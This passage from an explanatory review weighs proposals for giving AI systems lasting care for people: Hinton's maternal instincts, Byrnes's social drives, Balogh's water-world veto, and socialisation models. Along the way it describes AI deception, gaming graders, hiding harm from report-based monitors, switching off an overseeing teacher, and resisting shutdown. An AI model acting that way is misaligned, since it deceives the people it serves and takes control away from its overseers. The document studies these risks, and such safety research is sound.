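Other studies suggest that what a model learns from examples can be hard to change later. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through training. Supervised fine-tuning generally set their values, and later training on people's preferences between answers rarely changed them.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using survey questions on which, for example, most Democrats and most Republicans disagree. They fine-tuned eleven versions of a small Llama model, each on a different mixture of the two groups' answers, from all Republican to all Democratic. Then they tried to bring each version back to an even balance.

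More fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of answers returned every version to balance. Reinforcement didn't do this for some versions, whichever mixture of answers the researchers used to set the rewards.

The reinforcement method, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the rewards. If a model gives the Republican answer 999 times in 1,000 and GRPO samples eight answers at a time, the chance that all eight agree is 0.999^8, or about 99%. When they agree, they all receive the same reward, so there is no difference in reward for training to use. Liu and colleagues use this feature to explain a different result, but it probably helps to explain the stubborn preferences too.

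The same arithmetic affects kindness. Suppose the assistant writes eight replies to the mother with the feverish baby.

- If all eight are kind and score 0.7, each matches the average and training changes nothing.
- If four are kind and score 0.7, while four are brisk and score 0.9, the average is 0.8. Training makes the brisk replies more likely and the kind ones less likely.

So the argument that learning removes unrewarded concern depends on the model sometimes acting without concern and getting more reward when it does. Kindness could survive a lot of reinforcement if the model were almost never unkind, or if unkind replies never scored higher.

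When a preference forms may also matter. Liu and colleagues tried to override the models' answers after training. Among models trained in two stages, those that had leaned Republican since the first stage changed 2% of their answers under one intervention, while those that started neutral and became Republican later changed 10%. If the same is true of care, that is a reason to establish a kind character before reinforcement begins.

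However, expressing opinions in a survey isn't the same as caring about anyone, and the same inertia would preserve a cruel character as well as a kind one. The models were also small and received limited reinforcement. The longer training run that produced o3 made the model's honesty depend much more on what its grader rewarded.

### Raising the price of helping

A more direct test of a motive is to make acting on it harder. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, give the example of a man who volunteers at a charity to impress his date. If the date goes to work somewhere else, he will probably stop, while someone who wants to help the community should carry on. Longer shifts will eventually put off even a sincere volunteer, but they should put him off less.

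Mao and colleagues built a simulation to measure this *cost insensitivity*. A tall agent could pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it. A short agent could eat only yellow fruit, couldn't reach the trees, and often failed to pick fruit even from shrubs. The tall agent could help by picking yellow fruit and dropping it for its partner. The tall agent couldn't eat while crossing the desert between the yellow fruit and the red, so the researchers widened the desert to make helping a greater sacrifice.

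They gave the tall agent a penalty for being better off than its partner:

reward = own earnings − β × (own recent earnings − partner's recent earnings)

The penalty applies only while the tall agent's recent earnings exceed its partner's. If those earnings are 10 and 2, the penalty is 6 at β = 0.75, 4 at β = 0.5, and 2 at β = 0.25.

After training in deserts up to 15 squares wide, the agents faced deserts up to 20 squares wide. The agent with the highest β kept helping the most as the desert widened. The agent with the middle value helped less, and the one with the lowest stopped helping once helping required a sacrifice.

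Mao and colleagues concluded that they couldn't yet say anything about the agents' morality. An agent may keep helping because it is inflexible about everything. Ruling this out requires showing that the same agent responds normally to costs when nobody else's welfare is at stake, which they hadn't tested. The penalty also isn't quite concern for the partner, because the tall agent could reduce it by eating less itself.

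Even with the comparison, how much an agent will give up to help would show how strong its motive is, but not what the motive is for. Suppose one model values a user's good at 6 and another expects a grader to give it 10 for helping. If helping means giving up 8, the model that cares stops and the one that seeks reward carries on, so the test would rank the reward-seeker as more moral.

Højmark and colleagues' promise experiment can serve as a later version of the test for language models, although they don't present it that way. The model always had to fail its task to keep the promise, while the researchers varied what the grader rewarded. The late model's honesty changed a lot when only its beliefs about the grader and OpenAI's leadership had changed, so failing the task can't explain the difference. A similar experiment could vary what a user needs and test whether the model's help depends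 on that need or on what the grader rewards.

Redwood Research describes an *honest test* that comes closer to offering a parent the pill. Developers would truthfully give a model control over its own training in an isolated setting and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about its present reward should accept, even if the developers then decided not to release it. But such a model might not believe the offer, and a model seeking influence would refuse so that the developers would release it. If a model failed and the developers trained it until it passed, they might teach it only to distrust such offers.

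## Proposals to give AI systems lasting care for people

An AI system that controlled its own training could set its reward to the maximum, and could also remove any care for people that earlier training had given it. Geoffrey Hinton thinks that a system that really cared about people wouldn't want to remove that care.

### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

In August 2025, Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that companies should give their AI models "maternal instincts". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control. He therefore wants developers to make AI care about people instead of trying to dominate it. He bases this proposal on the relationship between a mother and her baby, the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls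 a more intelligent one.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, a preprint by Csaba Balogh of Semmelweis University dated November 2026, reports that someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun. He answered, "Not really," and added, "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself." Hinton made the proposal again in a lecture in Vienna in October 2026.

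Developers would build in a concern for people that outranks the system's concern for itself, but it isn't yet clear how, or how much the system would have to learn. Hinton thinks most superintelligent systems that cared about us would keep their maternal instinct "because they don't want us to die". The father who refuses an addictive drug because he would neglect his daughter reasons in the same way, judging the future by what he wants now.

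This reasoning covers only deliberate removal. A father whose concern shrinks by 2% with every unrewarded feed never decides to stop caring, and further training could weaken an AI system's care just as gradually. The reasoning also depends on how much the system could gain by switching its care off. Suppose a system gives people's good twice the weight of its own, and without its care it would do something that harms people by 5 units. That harm counts as 2 × 5 = 10 against switching its care off. The system would therefore keep its care if it stood to gain 8 units for itself, but would switch it off to gain 12, even though it cared about people more than about itself.

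The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that computers lack the biology of care, which in mammals includes hormones and circuits in the hypothalamus. The objection is strongest if caring requires feeling, because a system that feels nothing can't have a worse experience for someone else's sake. It is weaker as a prediction about behaviour, because Yoshida and Man's simulated agents had no hormones but still passed food to a hungry partner once the partner's need counted in their reward.

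Another objection is that maternal care is partly learned and sometimes fails, in humans and in other animals. Mice retrieve pups better with practice, and many of the monkeys Harlow raised in isolation were bad mothers. Developers who wanted to copy maternal care might therefore also have to copy the experience it depends on. They would need it to fail much less often than it does in nature, since one powerful system that stopped caring could harm far more people than one neglectful parent.

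Mothers also often overrule their babies, because a mother knows better than her baby what is good for it. Few adults would accept being overruled by an AI system for the same reason. Gopnik's point that carers have to respect the independence of the people they look after matters more when those people are adults.

### Byrnes's human-like social drives

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) starts from the drives behind ordinary friendship and pride. Byrnes doubts that love for humanity needs separate engineering, because he thinks love works on much the same principles. He imagines that someone has worked out how the brain produces intelligence and built a system that learns and plans in a similar way. The system pursues its reward ruthlessly, and its programmers ask him what reward function to write.

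He would build in versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, the pleasures of seeing others happy and of being admired. He would leave out their counterparts that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights. The system might first learn about human emotions by watching a lot of video. Programmers would then find the relevant concepts inside it and connect them to its reward. The approval would come from conversations with people, and the programmers could choose whose approval counted.

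Byrnes wants both drives because he thinks a powerful system with only Sympathy Reward would maximise pleasure by any means, for instance by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. In people, Approval Reward leads to pride in being honest and respecting what others want, which discourages such plans.

The system would learn what to take pride in. Byrnes gives the example of a man who might become a proud wine expert because people he admires love wine, or because he loves wine himself and comes to admire others who do. An AI system that learned in the first way would probably learn to seem honest, which Byrnes thinks is easier than learning to be honest. He prefers the second way. If the system found confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful, it might come to take pride in working out what is true and telling people. It could then advise them about the dangers of other AI systems.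 This is his favourite plan, though he says he hates it and expects it to fail.

Byrnes discusses several ways it could fail. The system might not count people among the beings whose feelings matter, just as most people don't count bacteria, or it might waste resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Sympathy might also lead it to slowly change what people approve of, until they approved of the heroin drips. Byrnes answers that a system with foresight could notice where its actions were leading. He adds that Sympathy Reward does nothing if it is weak enough and overrides everything if it is strong enough, so some strength in between should work. He accepts that this argument isn't conclusive, because the drive might become dangerous before it became strong enough to be useful.

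Byrnes was unsure for a long time whether people behave well only because they might get caught. If so, a system with far more power than people might stop behaving well. A superintelligent system, for example, might devise lies that nobody could discover, or brainwash people into admiring it. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. But he also worries about being caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, and he hardly minds annoying people when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he cares about being honest, not only about seeming so. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and a system can't change a cartoon character's opinion by brainwashing it. He thinks this kind of pride could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if developers set it up in the right way.

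Keeping the care in place is harder still. If people keep labelling situations as good or bad, and the labels shape what the system finds rewarding, new technology will eventually produce situations in which the labels are wrong, and the system will learn to follow those too. If people stop labelling, the system will go on learning about the world, and it may stop reacting to things as it used to. A system that learned to be moved by unhappy faces might feel nothing about someone it knows only from text messages. Byrnes leans towards continued labelling, and trusts the system to use foresight to protect the values it already has. Like Hinton, he therefore relies partly on the system wanting to stay as it is.

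One reader of his essay supported this part of the plan and suggested that an AI could reject a change to itself because it foresaw that the change would lead to torture. Another suspected that the drives towards friends and enemies come from the same process, in which case spite might return as the system became more capable. The second reader also worried that sympathy might fade with distance, so that the system cared mostly about one country's security.

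A third reader proposed relying on caution instead of care, arguing that a sufficiently cautious AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power, whatever else it wanted. Byrnes replied that such offers work only while people control what the AI can get, because once it can act freely in the world, it can take what it wants at no risk. The reader disagreed about how often this would matter but conceded that the flaw was real.

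### Balogh's water world

Balogh thinks a machine has to learn care before it can act like a mother. He therefore studies how one neural network, the "mother", can teach care to another, the "child", and whether the care lasts after the mother network is gone.

Balogh first considers a learner without such teaching. It adjusts itself only to increase its own reward, and nothing in its inputs indicates which outcomes harm other people. He proves that if two worlds differ only in which outcomes are harmful, the learner will develop in exactly the same way in both. The reward doesn't depend on which outcomes are harmful, so changing which ones are can't change any step of the learning.

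A reward-maximising learner could be a father whose only reward is his baby being quiet. Suppose milk and a sedative both quiet the baby, and he can't see or hear any difference in the results, but only the milk is good for the baby. He will learn to use whichever is more convenient, and he would learn the same thing if the sedative were good for the baby and the milk harmful.

The theorem shows that a learner needs some signal that depends on what happens to the other person. Self-regarding reward can still teach helping when it provides such a signal. For example, a hungry baby cries, so a learner rewarded for quiet usually has to feed it. Balogh points out that the other person's thanks can also be such a signal. He adds that the theorem leaves open whether richer training could produce care, and whether what a language model has read about care has an effect.

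In Balogh's simulated water world, people become thirsty at random and ask for water. The learner gets thanks worth 3 if it serves a request within two steps. It can also work on its own task for a separate reward. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and replacing it takes a step. Balogh gives the learner three things besides its own reward.

- A fixed list of harms, which is built in. Giving someone poisoned water scores 0, letting a request expire scores 0.2, and anything else scores 1.
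- A learned measure of how good an outcome for the other person the learner can still guarantee after each action.
- A veto, also built in. The learner may take only actions that the measure puts at 0.5 or above, and its own reward decides among them. If no action reaches 0.5, it has to take one with the highest score.

The measure has to look ahead, as in this case, where the water is poisoned and two steps remain.

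| Action | Score for what happens at once | Score the learner can still guarantee | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the water | 0 | 0 | No |
| Work on its own task | 1 | 0.2 | No |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 | Yes |

A learner that works on its own task harms nobody at first, but it then has too little time to replace the water and serve it. Balogh learned how much this delayed harm matters from a test whose criteria he had fixed in advance. The measure used in that test covered only immediate harm, and one of five learners kept letting people go thirsty when it could have helped. He reports that the test as a whole failed, partly because he had set some of the criteria badly.

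One proposal uses a veto rather than a fixed penalty, because a large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty. If thanks were worth 3 and neglecting someone carried a penalty of 100, the learner would neglect people whenever its own task was worth more than 103. A system that merely cared about people more than about itself would have the same weakness.

To keep the measure in place, one version prevents the learner's own reward from altering it. When Balogh removed the teacher and raised the reward for the learner's own task from 2 to 60, harm stayed at the lowest level possible in that world in all five runs. Bad teaching could still undo the measure. Suppose a share f of the measure's training comes from a source that always reports that everything is fine. An expired request then scores 0.2 × (1 − f) + f. When f is above 0.375, this score exceeds 0.5 and the veto no longer prevents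 people from going thirsty.

In the other version, further learning can change the internal representations that the measure relies on. The learner accepts a change only if it can still make every required judgement by a set margin. Otherwise it tries a smaller change or makes none. To test this rule, Balogh added a world in which the learner could say a harmful word to someone, and trained the learner to represent harmless and harmful speech as more and more alike. In one run, the learner completely rejected 72 of 120 proposed changes.

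He then tested three protected networks from 162 starting points each, 486 episodes in all. None of the networks caused avoidable harm. None of the 270 episodes that involved speech included a harmful word. In 54 of the other episodes, someone was bound to go thirsty, and the networks let this happen instead of giving poisoned water. Without a veto, a learner that always took the highest-reward action caused avoidable harm from 144 of the 162 starting points.

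The episodes last at most two actions and take place in worlds that Balogh had described completely. He supplied the list of harms, a correct model of what each action leads to, and the 27 kinds of situation and action that matter. When he let two people ask for water at once, the old measure allowed the learner to work on its own task with two steps left, which left time to serve only one of them. A language model would first have to work out from ordinary conversation who needs what, and Balogh leaves open whether large models can do this reliably enough. The protection would also preserve any judgement that was wrong.

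### Whether a veto is care

Costly care requires a desire for another's welfare, but Balogh's learner ranks actions only by its own reward. The veto restricts which actions it can choose but doesn't change how it ranks them. A father who stays at home because someone has locked the door isn't showing concern for his baby. In the test that failed, Balogh also ran the learners without the veto. Three of the five were still poisoning people late in the run, although their measure correctly classified this as harmful, so identifying harm hadn't given them a motive to avoid it.

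One could reply that the measure and the veto are part of the agent. A mother doesn't care less for her baby because she never considers leaving it hungry. The whole system also does things that a simple prohibition wouldn't. It discovered, without being shown, that it could replace poisoned water, and it put other people's needs first even when this meant losing a great deal of reward.

It also did well on something like the deception test. Balogh gave learners a new action, hiding, which earned a high reward but concealed what had happened to the thirsty person. A learner whose measure relied on reports hid at almost every step and caused about 22 times the unavoidable level of harm, while the reports showed none. A learner whose measure relied on the person's actual condition didn't hide when someone needed help. The simulation gave it access to that condition, but a real system would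 have only evidence, which it might be able to fake.

Balogh says one could call his mechanism an artificial conscience, which seems more accurate than calling it care, because once an action passes the veto, how good it is for others has no further effect on the learner's choice. The mechanism also doesn't support Hinton's claim that a caring system would want to keep its care. Balogh's guarantees assume that the learner can't remove the veto, and he has no general result on whether it would keep the veto if it could remove it. In a related simulation, learners could switch off the teacher, who interrupted their reward whenever they proposed something harmful, and they often did so when their own task was worth 6. By Balogh's formula, thanks would have had to be worth about 4.9 to prevent this.

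### Care through shared vulnerability

Other proposals build in less and rely more on what a system learns. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* proposes building artificial agents that have fragile bodies, can fail permanently, and are driven to keep themselves going. Such an agent would do best over the long run by keeping many options open, which the paper calls *empowerment*. Other agents can add to its options or reduce them, so it would learn to protect the agents it relied on. It might come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself, because it could predict the partner's behaviour almost as well as the movements of its own arm.

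The paper reports no new experiments, but cites a simulation of an agent and a pet. The agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that the pet could move more. Nobody had given it the goal of helping, but the pet's states were among those it was trying to keep varied. The paper cites Yoshida and Man's simulation of shared drives as its most direct support. Both simulations are better evidence for building concern into an agent's goals than for expecting concern to develop from vulnerability.

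Continued dependence would sustain this kind of care. That might work between agents that need each other, but a system that came to need people less would have less reason to protect them, and a superintelligent one might not need them at all. The paper also acknowledges that an agent with a drive to survive might resist being shut down, but argues that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. Hinton, however, sees the wish to stay alive as part of the danger.

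### Alignment by socialisation

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population of identical agents that learn good conduct from what people reward. In each situation, an agent can either complete its task or follow a rule of conduct. People reward one of the two, and only the agents that chose it reproduce. If every agent always completed the task, the population would die out the first time people rewarded following the rule. When people reward the task 80% of the time, the population grows fastest if 80% of its agents complete the task.

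The agents start with little more than a weak guess about what people want, then count what people reward in each kind of situation. If people have rewarded the task k times out of n, a share (1 + k)/(2 + n) of the copies will complete it next time. As n grows, this share approaches the frequency with which people reward the task.

The agents therefore learn to do what people reward, whether or not it is good for those people. If people reward flattery, the agents will learn to flatter. Brennan and colleagues point out that a badly designed environment can socialise an agent towards bad behaviour as effectively as a well-designed one can towards good behaviour.

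Their agents do resemble carers in one respect, because raising a task's value doesn't make them more likely to do it where people never reward it. In such situations, agents that had learned from experience completed the task about 0.7% of the time, however valuable it was, as long as they had met situations of that kind before. Agents that weighed the task against conduct by a fixed formula completed it more often as its value rose.

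How long this conduct lasts depends on how often it was rewarded. Suppose people have rewarded the conduct 100 times in some situation and have never rewarded completing the task, so that about 1% of the copies complete it. Developers then train the agents further in a setting that rewards only the task. After n rounds, the share that completes the task is (1 + n)/(102 + n), which reaches one half when n = 100, the same number of rounds that it took to form the conduct.

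The first violation comes much sooner. Someone who checks one randomly chosen copy each round will more likely than not have seen a violation by the twelfth round. With 1,000 earlier lessons instead of 100, that point moves only to the thirty-seventh round. If they check 100 copies each round, it falls to about the fourth. Where a single violation would be disastrous, Brennan and colleagues suggest a built-in prohibition that further training can't undo, though experience can't correct it if it is mistaken.

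The slow reversal depends on the agents remembering every lesson, so that each new one counts for less as they accumulate. The learner that lost interest in Joe's cookies had a constant learning rate of 0.1. At that rate, seven rounds of task-only training would reverse an agent's conduct however many lessons came before, raising its probability of completing the task to 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%, even if it started at zero. The agent would keep to the rules only if it regularly went back to people who rewarded it for doing so. Brennan and colleagues found that memory also mattered in small neural networks, but this doesn't establish that large language models learn the same way.

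An agent that remembers everything has the opposite problem of adapting too slowly. If people changed their minds after rewarding the same conduct 1,000 times, the agent would need about 1,000 more lessons before half of its copies did what people now wanted.
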